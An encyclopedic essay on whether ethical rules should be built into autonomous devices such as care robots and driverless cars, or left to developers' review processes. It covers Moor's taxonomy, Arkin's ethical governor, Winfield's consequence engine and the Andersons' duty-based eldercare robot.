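# Building ethical rules into autonomous devices: stakeholder consultation, specification, verification and the alternative of developer process

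## What it means to build ethical rules into a device

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave in ethically acceptable ways without a person directing each step. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish it from the larger field of robot ethics, which concerns how the people who develop, make and operate robots should behave. Both fields apply to autonomous devices, which are physical machines that sense their surroundings and act in them, sometimes without a human approving each action. Examples include care robots, humanoids, driverless cars and drones. People who work on such devices disagree about how much of the ethics should be built into the machine.

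A robot that helps an old woman at home might find her on the kitchen floor and be told not to call anyone. She may be unhurt and embarrassed, but she may also have a broken hip, or a head injury that makes her refusal hard to take at face value. Her daughter, who bought the robot, would want to know. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson observe in *Robot Be Good* that robots that assist the elderly can face ethical dilemmas in situations that look ordinary.

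Built-in ethical rules are constraints that a device itself represents and applies (some writers call this artifact-based ethics). For example, a robot's software might contain a rule that a clear refusal stands unless the person refusing can't say what day it is. The program consults that rule as it runs to determine what the robot does next.

The makers can also settle the question before the robot leaves the factory. They hold a risk review, conclude that a missed injury is worse than an unwanted call, and ship a robot that calls the daughter whenever its fall sensor trips. The robot has no rule about refusals, because the makers already weighed the harms in the review. The developer process consists of the reviews, risk assessments, standards and lines of responsibility that people use to try to make a device acceptable, before and after release.

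A human operator can instead decide on the night, over a video link from a monitoring centre. Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) say in *Ethics by Design* that the supervisor needs enough awareness of the situation to judge whether to step in, which a camera in a dark kitchen may not provide. They also describe avoiding the question altogether by controlling the surroundings so tightly that the machine can't deviate, as on smart highways where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. This would be hard to do in a private kitchen. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. In this case, a robot that does nothing leaves a possibly injured woman where she is.

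Who should work out the answer is a separate question. One view is that the stakeholders should, meaning everyone with a legitimate interest in how the device behaves: the woman, her daughter, visitors, carers, the maker and the regulator. This view is about where a rule comes from, so it is compatible with either a rule in the software or a decision made at the factory.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

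Much of the debate uses terms from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical-impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys are another example, because they reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

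An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security, but has no ethical rules of its own. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that checks the account and limits the day's withdrawals. A lift door that reopens when it meets an arm is also an implicit ethical agent. The design can also include vices, as in Moor's example of a home computer that a virus has turned into a spam sender.

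An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose its actions. Moor requires such a machine to process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. In 2009 he thought sophisticated examples were still science fiction. Ten years later Winfield and colleagues counted five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots and called them "arguably" explicit. In one, by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, a robot guarding a prisoner of war is attacked by the prisoner and must decide whether to retaliate. Its program contains a logic that marks actions as forbidden, permitted or obligatory.

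Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is normal adult humans. No existing device qualifies, but a care robot would if it understood the woman's embarrassment and freely chose whether to spare her.

The dispute over built-in rules concerns implicit and explicit agents. Winfield and colleagues hold that every non-trivial robot in real use has some ethical impact, and neither side's case depends on full ethical agents. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because he thinks full agency is too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agency too modest. Supporters of the developer process think a well-designed implicit agent can be enough.

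The line between implicit and explicit ethical machines is less clear than the kitchen example suggests, where the robot that dials whenever the sensor trips is implicit and the robot with a statement about refusals is explicit. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that the two may sometimes differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues use a looser standard than Moor and count a machine as explicit if someone can find normative premises directly in its programming or reasoning. A robot with a single rule about refusals meets that standard but probably fails Moor's. In another of the five demonstrations, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a robot declines an instruction when it infers that complying would damage it. It does so by reasoning about obligation and permissibility, but Winfield and colleagues think "implicit" is the better label because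 the design only averts bad outcomes for the robot itself.

The word "agent" is also disputed. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, doubt whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind, and write "ethical machine" instead. Still, the phrase "artificial moral agent", which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen introduced, remains in use. It means a machine that reasons about moral matters without real-time human input. It doesn't imply that blaming the machine would make sense, and Dignum and colleagues, who use the phrase freely, insist that accountability stays with the people who design, program, deploy or use the machine.

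### Ethics by design, in design and for designers

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, draws a distinction that fits the dispute more closely than Moor's because it classifies kinds of work rather than kinds of machine. An essay in Revista IDEES defines her three terms. Ethics by design is the technical work of building ethical reasoning into an autonomous system's behaviour. Ethics in design covers the regulatory and engineering methods people use to analyse how a system will affect the social arrangements it joins or replaces. Ethics for design consists of the codes of conduct, standards and certification that keep developers and users honest. Dignum's slides (2019) write the last term as "for Design(ers)", which makes it clearer that it applies to people.

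Building rules into a device is ethics by design, while the developer process covers ethics in design and ethics for designers. The meeting where the company preferred unwanted calls to missed injuries was an example of ethics in design. A professional standard requiring the company to hold such a meeting would be an example of ethics for designers.

Policy writers often use "ethics by design" to mean any design process that pays attention to ethics, which is nearly the opposite of Dignum's sense. The term is also broad in the technical literature. Dignum and colleagues use it for both the capability to reason about ethical aspects of a decision and the methods that guarantee behaviour stays "within given moral bounds", though a machine can stay within bounds without reasoning about them. They also remark that the decision to let artifacts take ethical action is itself an ethical decision.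 Somebody at the company must choose to give the robot a rule about refusals, so ethics by design always rests on some ethics in design, good or bad. The sides disagree about whether the work should stop at ethics in design.

### Ethical rules, safety limits and legal rules

Many limits on a robot are not obviously ethical. When the robot helps the woman to her feet, a safety limit caps the force of its arm. The cap concerns physical injury, engineers can measure it, and it stays the same whatever she wants. A legal rule may govern whether the robot can tell her daughter about the fall. That rule is binding because a legislature or court made it, and it varies by country.

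An ethical rule concerns what people owe one another, such as how far to respect a person's refusal when doing so may harm her health. It can apply where the law is silent, and it cannot be derived from an injury threshold. In Moor's everyday example, a robot may be fully competent to decide what someone should eat next, but she would still be justified in preferring to decide for herself, which is hard to restate as a point about safety.

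People dispute these borders, partly because one function can fall into more than one category. The fall alarm is a safety feature, but it also becomes an ethical matter when the woman says no. Lawmakers turn some ethical norms into legal ones, as they have with consent to medical treatment, and those norms are then both ethical and legal. Definitions don't help much. Dignum and colleagues suggest keeping "ethical decisions" for those that relate to, or directly affect, human dignity and well-being. That definition covers the woman's refusal, but it would seem to cover the force cap too, because a crushed arm affects well-being.

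Some critics doubt that ethical behaviour in robots amounts to anything more than safety. They call the robots built so far "safety plus" machines, which merely extend the range of safe behaviour. Winfield and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which a passer-by stops a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a large hole in the pavement. They argue that the act keeps her safe but is also moral because of the intention behind it. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do, and that an ethical robot is an instance of its designers' good intentions.

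It seems right that an act can be both safe and ethical, but this does little to support built-in rules. A barrier around the hole embodies somebody's good intentions just as well, without representing anything. Wallach, introducing a set of articles in Philosophy Now, expected machine morality to be mainly about making systems safe and making their actions reflect human values, which leaves open where safety ends and ethics begins. Some defenders of the developer process hold that a safe device is all anyone needs.

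### Specification, validation and verification

Wherever an ethical rule is kept, people have to state it precisely and check it. For example, researchers who consult stakeholders have written a formal version of this simple rule: if the user has fallen, the robot calls her emergency contact within two minutes, unless she tells it not to.

A specification states exactly what the device must and must not do. The sentence just given isn't one yet. It needs a definition of a fall that excludes a woman stretching on a mat, a starting point for the two minutes, such as when she hits the floor or when the camera detects her there, and a test for what counts as telling the robot not to call. The "unless" clause is a defeater, a condition that suspends or replaces the rule's normal response, and it is the most ethically important part of this rule.

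Validation is checking that the specification matches what people want. Suppose the engineers show it to the woman, her daughter and a nurse. The nurse may object that someone with concussion can say "don't call" clearly, and that a robot following the rule as written would leave her on the floor all night. Testing the robot against the rule would never reveal this problem, since the robot would be obeying the rule.

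Verification means showing that the device, or a model of it, meets the specification. For example, if a programmer has set the two-minute timer to restart whenever the user moves, a woman who keeps shifting about in pain never gets her call, although she has refused nothing and the rule requires the robot to make it. A few trials with an actor lying still would miss the fault. Model checking, in which a program examines every reachable state of a mathematical model for violations of a stated property, should find it, provided the model includes the timer. Engineers can also use runtime enforcement, which leaves the main program as it is and adds a component that monitors the device in operation and blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule.

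These terms apply to both approaches. A plain fall alarm also has a specification, which its makers can get wrong in the same ways.

### From Asimov's laws to neural networks

The best-known built-in rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Many of the stories show how such rules fail. In "Runaround", from 1942, a robot circles a pool of selenium on Mercury because a casually worded order and an unusually strong Third Law have balanced each other out. Moor adds that the clause about inaction might oblige a household robot to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, or to obstruct its owner's plans,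 since most plans carry some risk. The laws would also require a robot to override the refusal of the woman on the floor whenever respecting it would let her come to harm, because her refusal is an order and the First Law takes priority over orders. Winfield and colleagues note that nobody has seriously proposed the laws for real robots.

Research came much later. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in 1987, and in 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium under that name. AAAI lists Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as its chairs. The symposium's contents list (AAAI, 2005) includes a paper on Asimov's laws and another on ethical robots "via Mechanized Deontic Logic", the logic of obligation and permission. According to *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a complaint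 by a researcher whose paper the reviewers had rejected, every paper that discussed implementation did so in terms of logic, except one on neural networks. That may be too sweeping, since the list also includes titles on statistics and on a utilitarian robot, but explicit, readable rules were clearly a large part of the early research.

Large neural networks now control many of the newest robots. Engineers train such a network on examples of tasks, and it stores what it learns in a vast number of numerical weights, with no explicit rule for what to do when a woman refuses help. An engineer who wants the robot to follow such a rule must either train the network to follow it and then test whether the training worked, or add the rule as a separate component outside the network.

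## The case for building ethical rules into devices

Supporters of built-in rules want them only in some devices. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Macquarie University, defend such rules in detail in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree with their critics that a toaster only has to be reliable and safe. But they think driverless cars, care robots and robotic triage nurses will eventually have to make moral judgements, because safety alone won't always determine what these machines should do.

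Sometimes doing nothing allows harm. A merely safe robot won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't try to rescue someone who has fallen in either. A robot may also have to weigh one person's safety against another's, for instance when there isn't enough medicine for everyone who needs it. Safety can also conflict with other things people value. A robot designed only for safety would try to make sure a patient always took her medication, even if she had decided not to. Formosa and Ryan add the condition that handing the judgement to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. In the kitchen, that depends on whether anyone is watching the video link.

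Wallach and Allen made a similar case in *Moral Machines* (2009) about machines that serve many purposes and operate "untethered from their designers or owners". They argue, in a passage quoted in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), that people can trust such machines only if they have reason to be confident that the machines' behaviour satisfies appropriate norms. They think this goes beyond ordinary product safety, because a system that is to minimise harm has to consider the possible harmful consequences of its actions when choosing between them.

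### Unforeseen situations and fast decisions

A cash machine can do only a few things, so its designers can anticipate them all and build in a safeguard for each. In the introduction to their book *Machine Ethics* (2011), Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson contrast it with an eldercare robot, which has to weigh several ethical factors in situations its designers didn't all anticipate. Safeguards for the anticipated situations won't cover the rest, but a general principle might. Anderson and Anderson (2007) regard this as the main advantage of giving a machine principles instead of programming its behaviour case by case.

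Suppose the robot finds the woman sitting on the kitchen floor with her grandson, sorting through a box of photographs. A robot that calls the daughter whenever its fall sensor trips might do so here. A robot with a principle of weighing possible harm against a person's wishes could leave them alone, if its software could tell that nobody was hurt. This argument favours general principles much more than narrow rules. The rule that a clear refusal stands unless the person can't say what day it is, for instance, doesn't cover a woman who can't speak.

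Critics reply that makers could restrict where complicated devices operate, so that surprises are rare. The philosopher Scott Robbins calls this envelopment, giving the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a box where it can't hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan answer that enveloping driverless cars would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in. They also point out that nobody can put barricades around a care robot.

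Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, states his position in the title of a 2017 article, "The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents". His laboratory has worked on a robot architecture in which constraints block ethically impermissible actions. The robot uses social norms to select suitable actions, and it can reuse an action it learned in one situation when it meets a similar one. In one of the laboratory's examples, a constraint prevents a robot that reminds someone to take medicine from resorting to emotional manipulation. Reusing actions in similar situations partly addresses the problem of gaps, but it depends on the robot picking out the similarities that matter morally.

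Some decisions also come too fast for anyone to approve. Formosa and Ryan describe a split-second choice between swerving into a tree and killing the person in the car, or continuing forward and killing a child. A human driver would act on instinct, but software might have time to weigh moral considerations, and they think it is better to do so before a life-or-death decision wherever possible. They also sketch a very crude design for a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer, to maximise total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a simple version now, but leave open whether it should be built.

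A car in a crash has to act without asking anyone, but its makers could settle the priorities in advance, as they did with the fall alarm. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that the car needs moral rules of its own. Formosa and Ryan must also claim that crashes vary too much for the makers to settle everything beforehand, so the argument from speed relies on the argument from unforeseen situations. The argument from speed also applies much more to cars and drones than to care robots, since a robot beside a woman on the floor usually has minutes to contact someone.

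### Delegated judgement and readable rules

People hand tasks to machines because the tasks are dangerous or unpleasant, because too few people are available to do them, or because machines do them better. The Andersons argue that supervising every step would remove these benefits, so the machine has to handle any ethical questions the task raises.

The Andersons' example is a demonstration video of a robot that only sets and gives reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her on the medication's importance. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. The robot has promised to tell the woman when her favourite programme starts. When it does, she has guests and tells it to go away, and it replies "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons find the lecture paternalistic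 and think the relative's watching violates the woman's privacy. They doubt that the robot could tell when a more important duty should override a promise. They also object to the final remark because it encourages a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the robot can't have.

The video is good evidence that even a simple task can involve moral choices, but weaker evidence for built-in rules. The makers could simply delete the lecture and the remark about love from the script. The promise is harder to fix by editing the script, because whether the robot should keep it depends on what else is happening at the time.

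The same argument appears in military robotics. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, observe that designers are pushing humans "further downstream" in the decisions of autonomous systems. They conclude that the machines must adhere to moral standards, and that this applies to eldercare robots and robot nannies as much as to weapons. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* applies the point to people with mild cognitive impairment, who make up nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Robots might help them stay in their own homes by doing chores, scheduling medication and running safety checks. These people's refusals can be hard to interpret, so a robot that checks on them every day will face the problem of the woman on the floor fairly often.

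The last main argument is that people can read and dispute an explicit rule. Susan Leigh Anderson holds that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its actions by citing, in understandable language, the principle it used. In Scientific American, the Andersons imagined two care home residents who want the television remote at the same time. The robot hands it to one of them, and the other is upset until the robot explains to her that she watched her own favourite show the day before. She now knows that the robot's principle is taking turns, and can dispute it if she thinks it is wrong.

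Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that drivers tolerate a strange, unexplained route from satellite navigation, but people are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why. People can get an explanation by reading the rules in the design documents, asking the device for its reasons after a decision, or reconstructing what happened from a recording after something has gone wrong.

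This argument matters more for robots that run on neural networks, which contain no readable rule about refusals. However, a readable rule makes only part of the decision readable. If a neural network classifies the woman's mumbling as a refusal, people can see that the robot followed its rule about refusals, but not why the network classified the mumbling that way.

Formosa and Ryan don't claim that built-in ethics makes a device easier to trust overall. People can predict what an ordinary bomb will do, but a bomb with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. People may understand better why the constrained bomb acts as it does and still be worse at predicting its behaviour.

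### A modest version

Many supporters would be content with a device that handles only a limited set of moral questions. Its makers would list the situations in which it may decide for itself, give it rules for those, and have it refer everything else to a human. For example, the woman's robot might be allowed to decide when to repeat a reminder, but would have to contact the monitoring centre whenever she had fallen and seemed confused.

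Susan Leigh Anderson argues that a machine's ethical theory doesn't have to be complete, because people build machines for specific, limited domains. She adds that people shouldn't let machines act autonomously in domains where the correct behaviour is controversial. Formosa and Ryan also expect early systems to be narrow. They note that a system restricted to the ethics of war couldn't advise a family doctor on weighing a patient's privacy against the duty of care.

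The modest version is easier to defend, but it gives up most of the argument from unforeseen situations. The makers can list only the situations they have thought of, so the device has the least freedom to decide in the unforeseen situations that were supposed to show why it needed principles. The device also has to recognise when a situation is not on the list.

Supporters disagree about driverless cars. On Anderson's condition, a car shouldn't choose whom to hit when it can't avoid hitting someone, because ethicists disagree about that choice. Formosa and Ryan reply that people constantly make moral decisions despite disagreement, and that a car in an emergency has to do something. They also expect driverless cars to save thousands of lives a year, which they consider a strong moral reason to build them whether or not the disagreement ends. Anderson's condition seems better suited to care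 robots, where there is usually time to reach a human and where, as she and her husband argue, medical ethicists already agree about many cases.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Dennis and Fisher report that Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology generally receives credit for first implementing explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. The group built an ethical governor, a component that sits between the program that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within set limits. The group tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose control program proposed attacking every enemy target it identified.

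In one test the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the mission allows attacks. The control program proposes to attack. The governor first turns the sensor readings and mission data into simple statements:

- the target is inside the zone;
- the aircraft has identified the target;
- the target is a gathering of soldiers;
- the target is close to a cultural landmark.

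It then retrieves the constraints in force. Constraints from the laws of war are in a long-term store, which people can change only with two-key permission. The mission's rules of engagement are in a separate, short-term store.

An attack can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. One prohibition applies when "the aircraft has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark". The cemetery counts as a landmark, so both conditions are met. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible, and the aircraft continues its mission.

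The second test shows what happens when the constraints allow an attack. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy, and one obliges the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor then searches for a combination of weapon and release point that will probably destroy the target with as little other damage as possible. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of target importance. At the second-lowest level, low damage is acceptable but medium damage isn't. The governor rejects a release point that would damage the hospital and chooses one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

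The result is ethical only in the sense that it complies with the rules and numbers the group supplied, and the group describes the weapon statistics and the damage table as hypothetical. The tests also leave out the hardest practical problem, which is telling targets apart accurately in war. Arkin's group calls it a "major assumption" that machines can do this, and Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supply the relevant information at the start. The tests show that a program can apply formal versions of a few laws of war to a correct description of a scene and identify the rule that made it hold back, but not that a real aircraft could produce the description. When Hyman, a science writer, reported on the project, Arkin said he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense planned to use the design.

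Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could work for service robots. When the governor in the military version blocks an attack, the aircraft doesn't fire, which is usually the cautious choice. With a care robot in a home, doing nothing can be dangerous, so its rules must sometimes make it act. A later healthcare version from Arkin's group does initiate actions. It monitors conversations between a person with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, because the disease can leave people without the facial expressions that others rely on. If it detects signs of trouble such as raised voices, its rules select a spoken comment or a gesture.

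### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. The engine predicts what each of the robot's possible next actions would do to the robot and to anyone nearby, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

Winfield and colleagues explain the method with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions, with these scores:

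| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls in |

Under the ethical rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot picks the action that scores 4, which is going ahead right. It bumps into the human at some danger to itself, although two other actions were perfectly safe for it. If the human had been walking away from the hole, all her scores would have been the same, and the robot would have gone left or stood still.

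Under this rule any reduction in danger to the human, however small, outweighs any danger to the robot. A robot that followed it strictly would destroy itself to prevent an injury as minor as a stubbed toe. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but the designers made a moral choice when they wrote the second branch.

The group tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine and a goal on the far side of a 220 by 180 centimetre arena. A second robot, H, stood in for the human. The "hole" was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but H steered away from obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves.

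In the first trial A was alone, and it got around the hole every time. In the second trial, whenever the engine predicted that H would fall in, A left its path, headed H off and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that A succeeded in every run of this trial but don't give the number of runs.

They then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports 33 runs. A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14, although there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed that A failed because it started towards one robot, detected that the other was also in danger, turned towards that one and lost too much time to reach either, which Winfield calls dithering. Most of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same place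 or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other, and A was already on its way to the first robot when it detected the second danger.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute the dithering to a lack of memory. The engine starts afresh each time it runs, so A has no record of whom it has already chosen to save. They say that making the robot remember and keep to its first decision would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh when two people are in equal danger, since saving one is better than saving neither. The objection is more convincing if the danger changes after the robot has set off, because the robot would then keep heading for someone who no longer needed help. The researchers deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis,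 not an engineering one.

The setting was simple. The program already contained the position of the hole, cameras around the arena tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations. The engine assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, which people often don't do, and H always swerved when A got close. The experiment shows that a robot using a two-branch rule can predict harm to someone else and give up some of its own safety to prevent it, in real time. The short rule is easy to read but also easy to alter, and Winfield later worked on an experiment in which a small change to the code made an ethical robot harmful.

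The method also covers only one part of ethics. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* claims only an ability to attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. Dennis and Fisher note that simulation can predict a collision but isn't much use for predicting a threat to someone's free will. An engine of this kind might predict that the woman could fall again if she tried to stand, but it could not score what calling her daughter against her wishes would mean to her.

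### Principles learned from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine that could weigh such considerations. They began with a utilitarian program that added up the likely pleasure and displeasure each action would cause. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that they moved on because such a program could rate killing one person to save five as right, though most ethicists think it is wrong.

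The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program learn the procedure from them.

Their first system of this kind, MedEthEx, advised only on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scored each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction) on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

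In one training case, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on preventing harm but +2 on autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again to change his mind scores −1 on autonomy. The ethicists chose to accept the refusal. The program took four of the 18 possible cases, and four reversed copies as examples of wrong answers. It then searched for a logical rule that fitted all of them and was as general as possible, so that it might also cover the remaining 14.

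It arrived at the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The Andersons claim that nobody had stated this principle before, and Formosa and Ryan cite it as evidence that trying to build moral machines can teach people about morality. The explicit statement may well be new, but it follows closely from the answers supplied as input. These came from the writings of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the Andersons describe as reflecting a general consensus.

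The Andersons later put a principle of this type in charge of a robot's behaviour, using the Nao, a small humanoid. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show one decision in full. It is time for a patient's medication, and the robot can do six things: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with her, warn her, notify someone else or look for another task. The program scores each action on seven duties. Three of the duties have a score of zero for every action at this moment, including the duty to minimise harm to the patient. The other four look like this:

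| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so adding up the scores would not have produced this answer. The learned principle instead compares actions in pairs, by their difference on each duty. Reminding and engaging are easy to compare because they differ only on commitments, where reminding is two points better. Compared with charging, reminding is two points better on commitments and two points worse on readiness. Compared with seeking a task, it is two points better on commitments and two points worse on doing good. The principle therefore gives a two-point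 gain on commitments priority over an equal loss in readiness or in doing good. Dennis and Fisher note that the system can report such comparisons to justify its choice.

If the patient then refuses, the scores change. AZoRobotics describes an earlier version in which the robot backs off when missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. An overseer, probably a doctor, tells the system beforehand how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. As the risk grows, the robot can remind the patient again or eventually notify the overseer.

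A 2018 article by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describes an eldercare robot in both simulated and physical form. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given physical robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and the Bristol group's. The demonstrations show that a program can learn a readable principle from a few agreed cases and that a robot can act on it. But the eldercare robot had only six possible actions and a short list of conditions to detect, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". People also had to decide what the scores meant, including that notifying someone violates the patient's autonomy more than warning the patient does.

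The MedEthEx principle seems to apply to the woman on the kitchen floor, because she is refusing help. Under that principle, the right response depends almost entirely on whether her decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx had the further advantage that a health worker supplied this judgement by answering the program's questions about the patient. The robot in the kitchen would have to work out for itself whether the woman was refusing because she was embarrassed or because she was concussed.

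## The case for relying on developers and their process

A company that doubts its robot can distinguish embarrassment from concussion could leave that judgement to its staff, who would be accountable for the results. The robot would only have to be safe and reliable.

Much of the debate about this position responds to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher who recommends enveloping complicated devices. They examine six reasons for building machines that reason about moral matters, from preventing harm to learning more about human morality. They find none good enough and conclude that the people who want such machines should have to justify them. They object only to moral reasoning that goes beyond safety, not to safety features such as a lift door that reopens.

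*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers the critique point by point. Its eight authors, who include the Andersons and Winfield, replied separately and often disagree with one another.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts, argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, meaning that whatever the robot does might harm someone. He concludes that only morally competent robots can minimize harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this argument applies to far too many machines. Industrial robots have injured and killed people, so factory arms would need moral reasoning too. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, any fridge or kettle with an internet connection would also need it.

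Ben Byford, who runs a podcast on machine ethics, replies that engineers could put the moral reasoning in a central hub that serves every device in the house. A kettle would then not need its own moral reasoning, but that doesn't explain why a network of kettles needs any when better data security would do.

The critique relies on a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation because it could hurt a frail resident. Its trainers make sure it is reasonably safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, answers that the dog would be better for residents if it could understand their values and act on them. A robot without that ability might fail to notice that someone needs company. He is probably right, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked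 whether machines in care homes need moral reasoning, and a therapy dog can do its job without it, even if having it would help.

Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that are associated with a heart attack. It passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Lives depend on the call, but the operator keeps the moral role. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore reject the claim that machines in such settings will inevitably take on a moral role.

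Fabio Fossa, a philosopher and another of the eight, objects that Corti is the wrong test because it isn't autonomous. In his view, the moral role belongs to the task, so if people need moral judgement to do a task, automating the whole task hands over that judgement too. An emergency service would be doing this if it replaced its operators with software.

Alejandro Rosas disagrees in the same article. He thinks that if Corti could recognise heart attacks as reliably as a person, it could send the ambulance by itself, still without any moral reasoning. The job is so narrow that programmers could settle the few moral rules it needs in advance, as they do for a cash machine. Rosas's view seems stronger, because an emergency service can set an order of priority beforehand even for times when there are more callers than ambulances. Fossa shows that moral choices remain when people automate a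 task, but the makers can still make those choices themselves.

The Andersons add that the critique misstates their position. They consider it inevitable only that companies will build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they think those machines will need ethics of some kind.

### Safe machines and moral machines

People ordinarily prevent machines from hurting anyone by adding safety features, such as the guard on a lawnmower or the light that warns of a hot hob, and by limiting where machines can operate, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and call them that, and that machine ethicists should say what else they want if they are aiming for more.

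Fossa describes a case in which a robot feeds a woman whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, and the robot goes on feeding her without hurting her. It is working safely, but many people would think it was doing something wrong. The Andersons give an example in which the right action causes harm. A robot looking after a small child pushes him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

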